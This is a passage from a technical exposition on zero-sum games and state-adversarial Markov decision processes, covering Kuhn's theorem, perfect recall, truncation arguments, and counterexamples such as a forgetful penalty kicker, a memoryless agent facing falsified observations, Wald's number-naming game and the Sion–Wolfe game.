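The behavioural strategy therefore plays L then B with probability 2/5 × 1 = 2/5 and R then A with probability 3/5 × 1 = 3/5, the same probabilities as the mixed strategy. If the mixed strategy had instead played L then A with probability 1/10, L then B with 3/10 and R then A with 6/10, the behavioural strategy would play B after L with probability (3/10)/(4/10) = 3/4.

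If the player forgets the first choice, both positions are in the same information set, so a behavioural strategy must play B with the same probability after L and after R. The original mixed strategy plays B with probability 1 after L and 0 after R, so no behavioural strategy matches it.

The forgetful player can still carry out the mixed strategy by drawing a complete plan at random before play and consulting it later. A player whose plan is "R, then A" will play A without remembering R. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats the plan as information that the player's information sets leave out. Adding that information splits the information sets into finer ones that satisfy perfect recall.

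### Back to a saddle point in policies

Let π₁* and π₂* be the behavioural strategies that Kuhn's theorem gives for μ* and ν*. They form a saddle point only if neither player can gain by switching to another behavioural strategy, whereas von Neumann's theorem rules out gains from switching to another mixture of plans. The proof therefore also needs to convert behavioural strategies into equivalent mixtures of plans.

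A player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all the random choices before play. For each information set, the player draws an action with the prescribed probabilities and writes it into the plan. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions. In Sakos's proof, the action probabilities at each information set that play doesn't reach add up to 1, so they drop out of the calculation.

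*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, even without perfect recall, if play never passes through the same information set twice. This condition is needed because a plan has only one action for each information set. An SA-MDP always meets it, because each step makes the players' records longer.

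Suppose the agent switches to some other policy π₁, and let μ be an equivalent mixture of plans. Writing u for the payoff in the table of plans,

V(b; π₁, π₂*) = u(μ, ν*) ≤ u(μ*, ν*) = V(b; π₁*, π₂*).

The equalities come from realisation equivalence, and the inequality comes from von Neumann's theorem. The same argument for the adversary proves the other saddle-point inequality. Because the proof converts both μ* and ν*, both players need perfect recall.

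The players must also be free to use their full histories. Kuhn's formula may give a policy whose action depends on the first report as well as the latest one. If the agent could use only the latest report, that policy might not be available to it, and we could conclude nothing certain about the restricted game from the saddle point of the table.

### Endless play with discounting

A game that never ends has infinitely many histories, so the table of plans is no longer finite. To handle this, Kaplowitz and colleagues cut the game off after N steps, solve the finite game and let N grow.

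The cut discards the rewards from step N onwards. Let Rₘₐₓ be the largest absolute value of any reward. Then, for every pair of policies, the discarded part of the return is at most

εN = Rₘₐₓ(γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + …) = Rₘₐₓγᴺ/(1 − γ).

If Rₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 × 0.99ᴺ, which first falls below 0.01 at N = 917. The horizon required depends strongly on γ:

| γ | largest possible return | steps needed to bring the bound below 0.01 |
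| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

A saddle point of the N-step game is an approximate saddle point of the endless game, however the players act after step N. If only the agent switches policy, it gains nothing in the N-step game. In the endless game, the returns from its old and new policies each differ from their N-step values by at most εN, so it gains at most 2εN. The same bound holds for the adversary.

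The agent's policy also guarantees a return within 2εN of the best that any policy can guarantee. Its worst-case return in the endless game is at most εN below the value of the N-step game, which is at most εN below the value of the endless game. With γ = 0.99 and N = 917, the shortfall is less than 0.02, while returns can be as high as 100. That could be enough for an engineer, but the lemma is about exact equilibria, so the proof goes on to take the limit as N grows.

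For each N, we take a saddle point of the N-step game and extend its policies with arbitrary actions after step N. These saddle points need not converge as N grows, because a game may have several, and the chosen policy could alternate between two of them, one for even N and the other for odd N. The policies for even N alone would then converge.

If the action sets are finite, such a subsequence always exists. A behavioural strategy is a list of probabilities, with finitely many for each history. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, those at the first history converge along some infinite set of horizons. Those at the second history converge along an infinite subset of that set, and so on through the list. Taking the first horizon from the first set, a later one from the second, and so on, gives a subsequence along which every probability converges. Kaplowitz and colleagues reach this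 conclusion with Tychonoff's theorem, a general result about compactness. They call a set of strategies compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set.

The limit is a pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*), and we still have to check that it's a saddle point. The N-step return is a polynomial in finitely many of the probabilities, so it is continuous. The full return differs from it by at most εN, with the same εN for every pair of policies, so the full return is continuous too. Small changes to the policies early in the game have little effect on the return, and discounting limits the effect of even large changes late in the game.

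Write π₁ᴺ and π₂ᴺ for the policies from the N-step game. For all alternatives π₁ and π₂,

V(b; π₁, π₂ᴺ) − 2εN ≤ V(b; π₁ᴺ, π₂ᴺ) ≤ V(b; π₁ᴺ, π₂) + 2εN.

Along the subsequence, the policies converge, the returns converge with them and εN goes to zero. What remains is

V(b; π₁, π₂*) ≤ V(b; π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(b; π₁*, π₂),

which is a saddle point of the endless game. Continuity and compactness also ensure that each policy has a most damaging opponent, so its worst-case return is a true minimum and not just an infimum.

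### Sufficient, but not always necessary

The lemma's conditions together guarantee the equality, but many games satisfy the equality without meeting all of them. If each B(s) contains only s, the adversary has to report the true state, and the SA-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process. If its state and action sets are also finite and γ is below 1, one deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal from every starting state, so the agent needs neither memory nor a known initial distribution. Discounting is unnecessary in a game that goes on forever but has only zero rewards after step 50, because the tail is then zero.

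The assumption that the sets are finite can also be replaced. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves Kuhn's theorem for continuous action sets. For the minimax step, Glicksberg's theorem can replace the finite minimax theorem when payoffs are continuous and the sets of pure strategies are compact.

Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that Kuhn also proved the converse of his theorem, which most textbooks omit: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, the game must have perfect recall. So the step that converts mixed strategies into behavioural ones needs perfect recall in general.

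A game in which a player forgets can still have a saddle point in behavioural strategies, because the saddle point may not involve any of the mixed strategies that lack a behavioural equivalent. If the table of plans has a saddle point in pure strategies, Kuhn's theorem isn't needed, since a single plan is already a behavioural strategy. As long as play never returns to the same information set, every other behavioural strategy is equivalent to a mixed strategy, so neither player can gain by switching to one.

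Foo and Schipper also describe games in which perfect recall isn't enough for Kuhn's theorem. Their players may be unaware of some possible moves, and a player who reaches a position that should have been impossible might invent a false past to explain it. The theorem then requires a further condition that rules out such delusions. This problem doesn't arise in an SA-MDP, where both players know from the start which states, actions and reports are possible.

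The following table pairs the lemma's assumptions with the steps of the proof that use them.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-sum payoffs | Von Neumann's theorem; equality of the two sets | One table of numbers serves both players |
| Finite state, action and observation sets | Listing the complete plans; taking the limit | A finite table for each N; a convergent subsequence of policies |
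| At least one report in every B(s) | Listing the adversary's plans | A legal move for the adversary in every state |
| Fixed initial distribution b | Filling in the table | A single expected return for each pair of plans |
| Perfect recall for both players | Kuhn's theorem | One record for each information set, so that the conversion formula has one answer |
| Unrestricted full-history strategies | Returning from plans to policies | Freedom to use the policies that Kuhn's formula produces |
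| Bounded rewards (automatic with finite sets) | Truncation after N steps | A finite Rₘₐₓ in the bound on the tail |
| γ below 1 when play never ends | Truncation and the limit | A tail that shrinks to zero, and a return that varies continuously with the policies |

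## Counterexamples with forgetful or restricted players

By Kuhn's theorem, a player who forgets nothing can replace a random choice among complete plans with separate random choices at each decision. A forgetful player can't always do this, so the policy with the best worst case may not be part of any equilibrium.

Designers have reasons to build agents that forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving assistant that must judge the driver's skill but, for privacy, may not store information about the driver. Poker programs have forgotten unimportant details of earlier play to represent the present in finer detail. This technique was a key part of the first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em better than any human. A team whose members can't communicate during play also behaves like one forgetful player, because a member can't use what only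 another member knows.

### A penalty taker who forgets

In *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, Wichardt (2008) gave a finite game with no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Tewolde and colleagues turn it into a penalty kick. The kicker chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She scores if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way; otherwise the shot fails.

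To keep the numbers simple, let a goal be worth 1 and anything else 0. Suppose the kicker chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second time. She scores with probability pq if the keeper jumps right and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he jumps left, and her guarantee is the smaller of the two. Their product is

pq(1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

so the smaller one can't exceed 1/4. It equals 1/4 only at p = q = 1/2, which makes tossing a coin at each decision the only robust-optimal policy.

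The keeper can't hold her to 1/4. Any strategy he uses leaves one side open at least half the time, and a kicker who always chooses that side scores with probability at least 1/2. The lowest cap he can put on her scoring probability is therefore 1/2, which he achieves by tossing a coin. Since her best guarantee of 1/4 is below this cap, the game has no saddle point. The robust-optimal kicker scores with probability 1/4 against every keeper, so she could always do better by switching to a side he leaves open at least half the time.

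A kicker can guarantee 1/2 by tossing one coin before play and using the result to go left twice or right twice. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) describes the same remedy for Wichardt's original game. Tewolde and colleagues object that using the coin's result at both decisions is itself a form of memory, so a player who really forgets can't do it.

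The kicker's behavioural strategies don't form a convex set. Each strategy can be written as its probabilities of left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. "Always left" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "always right" is (0, 0, 0, 1), and their average is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). Two separate coin flips can't produce this average, because if both directions are possible at each decision, left-right is possible too. Without convexity, as Carminati and colleagues point out, the minimax theorem doesn't apply, and max-min can be lower than min-max.

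In the penalty game, the keeper's lowest cap is the same whether the kicker uses one coin or two. This holds more generally. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) notes that a player who never passes through the same information set twice has a deterministic best response to any fixed opponent. A forgetful player can carry out a deterministic plan, so forgetting doesn't help an opponent with perfect recall set a lower cap. It can only lower what the forgetful player can guarantee. A behavioural equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some behavioural strategy still guarantees the value of the game with one coin.

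Čermák and colleagues give a test for whether a game has a behavioural equilibrium when its players have A-loss recall, meaning that every loss of information can be traced to forgetting one of their own actions. Such a game has a behavioural equilibrium exactly when the same game with perfect memory has an equilibrium that prescribes the same behaviour at all the positions a forgetful player confuses. The penalty game fails this test because a kicker who remembers must kick left after choosing left and right after choosing right. For other kinds of forgetting, passing the test guarantees an equilibrium, but some games that fail it also have one.

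### A team without a shared coin

Carminati and colleagues describe a signalling game in which the forgetful player is a team of two. Chance draws a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to one member, the sender. The sender announces a bit, which may be false, to her teammate and their opponent, who then each guess the drawn bit. The team gains 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

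If the sender always tells the truth, the opponent learns as much as the teammate and the team always loses. Making the signal less reliable confuses both listeners equally. Suppose that after a particular signal, the true bit is 1 with probability r and the teammate guesses 1 with probability g. The team wins with probability (1 − r)(1 − g) if the opponent guesses 1, and rg if the opponent guesses 0. By the same argument as for the kicker, the smaller of these is at most 1/4. An opponent who knows the team's strategy can therefore hold the team's expected payoff to at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The team can guarantee −1/2 by having the sender announce a random bit, independent of the true one, and the teammate guess by tossing a separate coin.

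Now suppose the team members toss a coin together before play and keep the result secret. If the coin lands heads, the sender announces the true bit and the teammate repeats it. If it lands tails, the sender announces the opposite bit and the teammate reverses it. The teammate is always right. The opponent hears 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the true bit is, and so is right only half the time. The team's expected payoff rises to 0. It can't rise further, because the opponent can always guess at random.

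We can treat the team as one player, a coordinator who makes all its decisions. The coordinator knows the bit when choosing the signal but forgets it before guessing. Separate coins correspond to a behavioural strategy and the shared coin to a mixed strategy. Conversely, we can treat the forgetful player in any zero-sum game as a team with one member at each information set.

The strategy that secures −1/2 is called a "team max-min equilibrium", although it isn't an equilibrium in the coordinator's game. The name fits the game in which each team member is a separate player who can change only their own strategy. Carminati and colleagues cite von Stengel and Koller's result that, against a single opponent, the team max-min equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of that game that are best for the team. A coordinator can change the sender's and the teammate's strategies at the same time,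 which rules out many pairs that would otherwise be stable.

### Forgetting whether a decision has already come up

A player can also forget having already faced a decision. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, consider a driver who can't tell which of a motorway's two exits she is approaching. A policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the motorway, and a camera guarantees that he catches her at the second exit. She gains 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her.

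If she drives on at each exit with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a fixed q above zero, this curve bends upwards in p, so the driver does best by either always driving on or always taking the first exit. At q = 0, taking the first exit is best. The policeman would then know where to wait, and the driver would want to change again, so no behavioural equilibrium exists.

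The driver still has a best guarantee. For any p, her guaranteed chance of escape is the smaller of p² and 1 − p, which is highest where the two are equal, at p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Her chance is then at least 0.382, while the policeman can only ensure that it is at most 0.5. All the payoffs in this game are whole numbers, but the best policy requires an irrational probability. Čermák and colleagues show that this can also happen in games with A-loss recall, where a player never faces the same decision twice.

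Lambert and colleagues propose weaker kinds of equilibrium that always exist. Roughly, each decision must be the best one available, given how the player will act at other decisions. A strategy from such an equilibrium may have a poor worst case. Suppose the kicker in the penalty game always chooses left and the keeper always jumps left. The kicker can't gain by changing only one of her two choices, because the shot would still fail, and the keeper has no reason to change either. This pair is therefore an equilibrium in the weaker sense, but the kicker never scores, while tossing a coin for each choice would give her a goal in a quarter of games.

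### How hard it is to find the best guarantee

With perfect recall, a two-player zero-sum game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With a forgetful player, finding a max-min strategy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all such games. Carminati and colleagues treat the two kinds of randomising separately for games in which both players may forget but always know how many moves have been made. For mixed strategies, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to NP problems. For behavioural strategies, it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers believe to be a harder class. A problem in Σ₂ᴾ is to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply, and any question about guarantees has this form.

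Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the answer has to be very precise, and that it is just as hard in two-player zero-sum games where one player has perfect recall. A best response is easy to compute under A-loss recall, but Čermák and colleagues prove that finding a max-min behavioural strategy and checking for an equilibrium are still NP-hard.

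Standard equilibrium solvers can fail on these games without any sign of failure. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which many poker programs use, reduces a player's regret separately at each information set, where regret is how much more the player could have earned by acting differently. With perfect recall, low regret at every information set implies low regret overall. Bošanský and colleagues give a game with a forgetful player where this isn't true. The best guaranteed payoff is −1, but the method can settle on a pair of strategies that has no regret at any information set and a payoff far below −1. Changing a single number in the game can make that payoff arbitrarily low. The same problem arises when the kicker always goes left and the keeper always jumps left.

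Bošanský and colleagues therefore search for the max-min strategy directly. Their algorithm narrows down the possible strategies until it finds one whose guarantee is within a chosen distance of the best. It may take exponentially many steps, but it typically solved random games with up to 5,000 states within a few minutes. For mixed strategies, Carminati and colleagues convert a game with a forgetful player into an equivalent one with perfect recall, so that ordinary solvers work. The new game can be exponentially larger, and its size depends mainly on how much information the player can forget.

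### A memoryless agent in a two-stage decision process

Markovian policies, which use only the latest observation, are common in reinforcement learning. An agent with such a policy may forget its own earlier actions, as the kicker does. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a small state-adversarial decision process to find out how much an agent's memory matters when an adversary can falsify what the agent observes.

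The process starts in s₀, which the adversary must report truthfully. If the agent plays A, the next state is s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. If it plays B, the next state is s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. (Playing C costs 10, so we can ignore it.) The adversary may report s₁ as s₁ or s₂, s₂ as s₂ or s₃, and s₃ as s₃ or s₁. The agent then acts once more and receives a reward that depends on the true state:

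| True state | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s₂ | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₃ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent hears "s₃". If it played B at the start, the true state must be s₂, and playing B again earns 2. If it played A, the state could also be s₃, where B loses 2. A Markovian agent doesn't remember its first action, so it has to respond to "s₃" the same way in both cases. A Markovian adversary's report can depend on the true state but not on the agent's first action.

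When both players can use the full history, the value is 0. The adversary can report s₃ every time the agent starts with A, and s₂ every time it starts with B. The reports then contain no information, and the agent can do no better than play B, which earns 2 half the time and loses 2 the other half. The agent can also secure 0 by playing A and then B regardless of the report. The strategy pair that Kaplowitz and colleagues list for this case is an equilibrium.

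A Markovian adversary can't hide the state so well, because in s₂ it would need to report s₃ after A and s₂ after B. Let q be the probability that it reports s₂ truthfully, and consider two plans for the agent:

- Play A, then B if the report is s₂ and C otherwise. This earns ½[2q − (1 − q)] = 1.5q − 0.5.
- Play B, then B if the report is s₃ and C otherwise. This earns ½[2(1 − q) − q] = 1 − 1.5q.

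The average of the two is 0.25 for every q, so at least one of the plans always earns 0.25 or more, and the adversary can't set a cap below 0.25. Kaplowitz and colleagues find that it can reach this cap, for example by reporting s₁ as s₂, reporting s₃ truthfully and tossing a coin between the two possible reports of s₂. They give 0.25 as the value of the game with Markovian strategies.

### What the value of 0.25 means

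Kaplowitz and colleagues pair this adversary with an agent that plays A at the start, then A on hearing "s₁", B on hearing "s₂" and C on hearing "s₃". They call the pair a Markovian equilibrium. It does earn 0.25, and the agent can't do better against this adversary. The adversary, however, can do much better against this agent. If it reports s₂ as s₃, the agent plays C and loses 1. If it reports s₃ as s₁, the agent plays A and loses 2. By the paper's own rewards, the agent's expected return is then

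½ × (−1) + ½ × (−2) = −1.5.

This adversary is also Markovian, so the listed pair is not an equilibrium even when both players are restricted to Markovian strategies. The equilibrium gap is 0.25 − (−1.5) = 1.75. The agent's policy is only a best response to the best Markovian adversary.

The agent's answer to "s₁", a report that the listed adversary never sends, only partly explains the low guarantee. If the agent played C after that report, it would lose nothing in s₃, but the adversary could still make it lose 1 in s₂ by reporting s₃. The guarantee would rise to −0.5, still less than the 0 the agent could get by playing A and then B every time.

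No Markovian policy that randomises separately at each decision can guarantee more than 0. An agent with such a policy responds to a report in the same way whether it began with A or B, so the most damaging report in each state is the same in both cases and the adversary gains nothing by remembering the first action. An adversary that remembers can hold every policy to 0, so a Markovian adversary can also hold this agent to 0. No Markovian equilibrium exists with separate randomising, because the best guarantee is 0 and the lowest cap is 0.25.

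The agent can guarantee a return of 0.25 against a Markovian adversary by tossing one coin before play to choose between the two plans above. It must use the result of that toss again at the second stage, where it can also infer from the result which action it played first. If it tosses a new coin whenever the plans differ, an adversary that reports s₁ as s₂ and s₃ as s₃ reduces the agent's return to −0.25.

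These calculations give the following values for different combinations of players:

| Agent | Adversary | Best guarantee | Lowest cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markovian, separate coins | Markovian | 0 | 0.25 |
| One coin to choose a Markovian plan | Markovian | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full history | Markovian | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Markovian, separate coins | Full history | 0 | 0 |
| Full history | Full history | 0 | 0 |

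Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that the agent is strictly worse off against an adversary with memory, even if the agent has memory too. The table supports this for an agent that can remember its first action, whose guarantee falls from 0.25 to 0. A memoryless agent with separate coins can guarantee only 0 against either adversary. It can get 0.25 if the adversary has to commit to a reporting rule first and the agent can choose its policy in response.

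### Choosing a controller with limited memory

The order of commitment matters in practice because an engineer usually deploys a controller before an attacker decides what to do. If the attacker can study the controller first, the engineer needs to know what performance the controller guarantees. A solver's min-max value can overstate this guarantee when the controller can't remember or can't randomise. Computing the guarantee of a given Markovian controller in an SA-MDP is relatively easy, but finding the Markovian controller with the best guarantee can be much harder.

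The engineer should also avoid assuming that the attacker has the controller's limitations. The agent's memory limit is part of its design, but the attacker may not share it. The agent that tosses one coin to choose between the two plans guarantees 0.25 against a Markovian adversary. Against an adversary that remembers the first action, it can lose 0.5 on average, because the adversary reports s₃ after A and s₂ after B, and the agent answers C in both cases. Playing A and then B guarantees 0 against both adversaries.

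A small amount of memory can remove the gap. The kicker only needs to remember one choice, and the team only needs one shared coin toss. A controller could get the same benefit by drawing a random seed before the start and storing it until the end, and several controllers could do so by sharing a seed. The attacker must not learn the seed. If the opponent in the signalling game knew how the coin landed, he could decode every signal, and the team would always lose.

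Restricting the agent to deterministic policies causes a similar problem, because the average of two deterministic policies isn't usually deterministic. In the dial game, the agent had to randomise to reach the best guarantee. But the restriction doesn't always lower the best guarantee. Playing A and then B is both deterministic and memoryless, and no policy of any kind guarantees more against an adversary that uses the full history.

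An engineer can check for this by computing the equilibrium gap between the simple controller and an adversary, provided the adversary's cap on return applies to every policy, including those with memory and randomness. If the gap is zero, the simple controller is robust-optimal among all policies. Otherwise, the gap is the most that the guaranteed return could increase if the controller were allowed to remember more or to randomise.

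## Counterexamples with unknown starting states, infinite choices and endless horizons

Robust-optimal policies can differ from equilibrium policies even with perfect memory and free use of randomness. The lemma for SA-MDPs also assumes a fixed initial distribution, finite sets of states, actions and reports, bounded rewards, and discounting if play never ends.

### One policy for every starting state

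Zhang and colleagues describe a process with three states and two actions. Action a₁ leaves the state unchanged. Action a₂ moves the process from s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃, and s₃ to s₁. The agent earns 1 for playing a₂ in s₁ and for playing a₁ in s₂ or s₃, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

If the reports were always true, the agent could earn 100 from every state by playing a₂ in s₁ and a₁ elsewhere. The adversary can reduce this policy's return to 0 by reporting s₁ as s₂ and the other two states as s₁, so the agent always picks the wrong action. The policies in the following table ignore the reports, so their returns are also their guarantees.

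| Policy | from s₁ | from s₂ | from s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a₁ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always a₂ | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| a₁ or a₂ with equal probability at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| a₂ once, then always a₁ | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| a₂ twice, then always a₁ | 99.01 | 0 | 99 |

A policy is state-robust optimal if no other policy has a higher guarantee from any starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that no Markovian policy is state-robust optimal here, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that no policy with full memory is either.

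Suppose some policy did. It would have to guarantee 100 from s₂ and s₃, as "always a₁" does, and at least 50 from s₁, as mixing a₁ and a₂ evenly does. Suppose also that the process starts in s₁ and the adversary reports the state truthfully. An agent that always played a₁ would earn nothing, so at some step the policy must give a₂ a positive probability. Before the first such step, the agent has observed "s₁" every time and has always played a₁.

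An adversary can produce the same record when the process starts in s₃ by reporting s₁ every time. The agent then plays a₁ every time, and the process stays in s₃. When the agent reaches the step where it may play a₂, it cannot tell the two cases apart. Playing a₂ in s₃ earns 0 instead of 1, and the agent cannot make up the loss later because it was already earning the maximum. The guarantee from s₃ is therefore below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

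Memory doesn't help because the agent remembers only its own actions and the reports, and the adversary controls the reports. Waiting doesn't help either. If the agent plays a₁ for 69 steps, then a₂ once, then a₁ forever, it gets about 50 from s₁, but its return from s₃ also falls to about 50.

### Known, chosen and unspecified starts

The theorem is consistent with the lemma because the lemma allows the policy to depend on the initial distribution b. If the agent knows that the process starts in s₁, it can guarantee 100 by playing a₂ once and then a₁. If it knows that the process starts in s₂ or s₃, it can guarantee 100 by always playing a₁.

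Suppose instead that chance picks each starting state with probability 1/3. An adversary that always sends the same report tells the agent nothing, and the three states remain equally likely whatever the agent does. On average, a₁ then earns 2/3 per step and a₂ earns 1/3. Always playing a₁ is therefore robust-optimal, with a guarantee of 66.7, and it forms an equilibrium with this adversary.

If the adversary picks the starting state, the same policy guarantees only 0, because the adversary can choose s₁. The agent does better by choosing at random, before play, among "always a₁", "a₂ once, then a₁" and "a₂ twice, then a₁". If it chooses each with probability 1/3, it gets about 66.3 from every starting state. The adversary can limit the agent to about 66.3 by choosing each starting state with probability close to 1/3 and always sending the same report. The equivalence holds in this game too,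 because the choice of starting state is part of the adversary's plan.

In this game, a state-robust optimal policy would have to achieve the best possible guarantee from each of three starting states, and no policy does. The best guarantee from each state is 100 when the agent knows where it starts, but no single policy guarantees more than about 66.3 from all three, so every policy falls at least 33 short of the best guarantee from some state. An engineer who wants an equilibrium policy has to specify how likely each starting state is or let the adversary choose the state.

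### When both players see the state

One policy can be optimal from every state if the agent knows which state it is in. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 (Neyman, 2026, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*). In these games, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. The state and the two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley proved that with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the game has a value from every state, and each player has a single stationary strategy that is optimal from all states. A stationary strategy chooses actions using only the current state.

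The proof solves one small table for each state. Let v(s) be the value from state s, and let a and d be the two players' actions. Then v(s) is the value of the table with entries

R(s, a, d) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′).

The unknown values appear on both sides, but recomputing the tables repeatedly from any starting guess leads to a single solution, for the same reason as with the worst-case return of a fixed policy. In each state, the agent then plays an optimal mixture for that state's table. For the T/B game played forever with γ = 0.9, the equation is v = 0.4 + 0.9v, so v = 4, and the row player picks T with probability 4/5 in every round.

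Both players know which table they are playing, so each state can have its own mixture. But in the three-state process, the agent may have the same record in s₁ and s₃, and then it has to use the same probabilities in both, although a₂ is right in one and a₁ in the other.

### Naming the larger number

The lemma also relies on the sets of actions being finite. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and if the numbers are equal, both score 0. According to *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012), Abraham Wald introduced this game in 1945 to show that the minimax theorem can fail when both players have infinitely many strategies.

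Any number n loses to n + 1, so every pure strategy guarantees only −1. Randomising doesn't help. Suppose the maximiser names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. An opponent who names 10 reduces the expected payoff to about −0.997, and larger numbers bring it as close to −1 as the opponent likes. The same is true of every other mixture, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the opponent can always find a number large enough to win almost every time.

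Every strategy therefore has the same guarantee, −1, so all of them are robust-optimal. By symmetry, every minimiser strategy sets a cap of 1. The equilibrium gap is 2 for every pair of strategies, so no strategy belongs to an equilibrium.

Wald's game has no value even in a weaker sense. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) defines a value as a number that each player can secure to within any ε > 0. The earlier game with payoffs −1/n has such a value, 0, although no strategy reaches it. In Wald's game, the maximiser can't secure more than −1 and the minimiser can't hold the payoff below 1, so no number meets this definition.

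If the rules capped numbers at 1,000, both players would name 1,000 and the value would be 0. Any other cap gives the same value, but the equilibrium strategy is always to name the cap. As the cap rises, these strategies don't converge to any strategy in the unlimited game. The lemma's proof uses compactness to rule this out.

Some mathematicians restore an equilibrium by broadening the definition of a mixed strategy. Ordinary probability is countably additive, meaning the probability that one of an infinite list of separate outcomes occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Finitely additive strategies have to satisfy this rule only for finite lists, so they can give each number probability 0 and still give the set of all numbers probability 1. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) finds equilibria of Wald's game among these strategies.

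But the expected payoff can then depend on the order of averaging. Suppose both players use a strategy of this kind. Whatever number the first player picks, the second player's number is larger with probability 1, so averaging over the second player's number first gives −1. Averaging over the first player's number first gives 1. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) points out that choosing one order gives one player an advantage in a symmetric game, and proposes a different solution in which the game is fair. Both kinds of solution are of little use in a controller, because it can't draw an actual number from a strategy that gives every number probability 0.

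### A bounded game without a value

Sion and Wolfe (1957), in *On a Game Without a Value*, showed that the minimax theorem can fail even if the players choose from a bounded range. The maximiser names a number x between 0 and 1, and the minimiser names a number y between 0 and 1. The payoff is

- −1 if y is above x and below x + 1/2,
- 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

*All Games Have Equilibria* describes the game as a Colonel Blotto contest. Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and the minimiser already has half a unit on the second.

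The maximiser can guarantee 1/3 by naming 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. No strategy guarantees more. If the maximiser names a number x below 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, the minimiser can name 1. The payoff is then 1 when x is below 1/2 and at most 0 otherwise, so its average is at most 1/3. If that probability is above 1/3, the minimiser can name a number y just below 1/2, close enough that x is below y with probability at least 1/3. The payoff is then −1 with probability at least 1/3, so its average is at most −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3.

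The minimiser can cap the payoff at 3/7 by naming 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To see why no cap is lower, suppose one were:

- The maximiser could name 1, which earns 1 unless y is exactly 1. The minimiser must therefore name 1 with probability above 4/7.
- The maximiser could name 0. To keep that payoff below 3/7, the minimiser must name numbers between 0 and 1/2 with probability above 1/7.
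- The maximiser could then name a number just below 1/2, which earns 1 against y = 1 and against almost all of those smaller numbers. The payoff is more than 4/7 + 1/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

The best guarantee is therefore 1/3 and the lowest cap is 3/7. The maximiser's mixture of 0, 1/2 and 1 is robust-optimal, but it doesn't form an equilibrium with any strategy of the minimiser. The two players' possible gains from switching always add up to at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so the game doesn't even have an ε-equilibrium when ε is below 1/21.

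The range of choices is compact here, but the payoff jumps when y crosses x or x + 1/2. Glicksberg's theorem, which guarantees a value for games with continuous payoffs, also allows jumps if the payoff at every jump takes the value that favours the same player. If we change both zeros in the rules to 1, the maximiser can name 1 and always earn 1. If we change both to −1, the value is 0. The maximiser guarantees it by naming 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the minimiser by naming 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

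Rounding the choices to a grid can hide the problem. If both players may name only 0, 1/2 or 1, the game is finite and has a value of 1/2, and a solver would return a strategy in which the maximiser names 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the opponent can name any number, this strategy guarantees only 0, because the opponent can name 1/4. An engineer who replaces a continuous set of disturbances with a grid should check the resulting controller against disturbances between the grid points.

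### Rewards that grow as fast as the discount shrinks them

If the set of states is infinite, the rewards can be unbounded, and discounting may then fail to give a return at all. Suppose the state records the step number t, and the reward at step t is γ⁻ᵗ when t is even and −γ⁻ᵗ when t is odd. With γ = 0.9, the reward at step 50 is about 194. Discounting multiplies each reward by γᵗ, which leaves

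1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

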